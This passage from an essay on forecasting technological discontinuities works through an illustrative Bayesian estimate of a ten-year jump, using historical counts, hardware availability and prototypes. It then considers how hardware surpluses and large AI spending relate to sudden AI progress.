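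Heninger reports that many of his graphs had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which is some evidence of how often pauses are followed by jumps. To estimate the frequency, someone could mark every flat stretch in the graphs without looking at what came next, then count how many preceded a jump.

Grace's data are more useful once a jump has begun. Growth changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect the faster pace to continue for a while, as it did in image recognition after AlexNet.

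### A worked estimate

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that, in the next decade, a particular technology will jump ahead by at least ten years of progress at its previous rate. The starting frequencies below come from the two counts. The adjustments are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

AI Impacts found an average of one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years, or 1% a decade. It found 20 robust jumps of ten or more years of progress, 14 of them large, so the rate for all 20 is about 1.4% a decade. Multiplying Sempere's figures of 24% and 1% a year gives 2.4% a decade. A forecaster might start at 2% a decade.

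The next step is to adjust for plentiful hardware:

new odds = old odds × (share of jumps with the sign ÷ share of ordinary decades with the sign)

Suitable hardware was already available before at most three of the ten large jumps, or 30%. If it is also available in 20% of ordinary decades, using 30% means it is 1.5 times as common before a jump. Its presence then raises the odds of a jump from 2:98 to 3:98, a probability of about 3%. A forecaster who thinks the ten cases understate the link between hardware and jumps might use 60% instead of 30%, which gives about 6%.

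A working prototype of a new design should be a stronger sign that a jump is coming, as it was for fibre and DNA sequencing. Suppose prototypes exist before 80% of jumps but in only 10% of ordinary decades.

| What the forecaster knows | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a jump within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1 | 2% |
| Hardware is plentiful (30% against 20%) | 1.5 | 3% |
| Hardware is plentiful (60% against 20%) | 3 | 6% |
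| As in the row above, and a prototype works | 24 | 33% |
| Hardware is as plentiful, but there is no prototype | 0.67 | 1.3% |

With these numbers, if hardware is plentiful but there is no prototype, the chance is slightly lower than it was at the start. The 33% is probably too high. Cheap parts make prototypes easier to build, so the two signs overlap, and multiplying them counts some of the evidence twice.

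The forecaster also has to check whether the surplus is big enough to produce such a jump. Suppose 32 times as much hardware is available as one copy of the new design needs, and performance rises in proportion to the hardware used. That surplus equals 19 years of progress for a technology that had been improving by 20% a year, but only 16 months for one that had been improving 13.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier for AI's effective input.

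A commenter on Sempere's post made a similar point about spending on AI, when the largest projects cost about $100 million. Even a secret $1 trillion project would have been just under four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. But four years of AI progress arriving at once would be a very big event. The 2% starting point doesn't apply to the jumps people worry about in AI, which could be worth only a year or two of earlier progress, because neither AI Impacts nor Sempere counted jumps that small.
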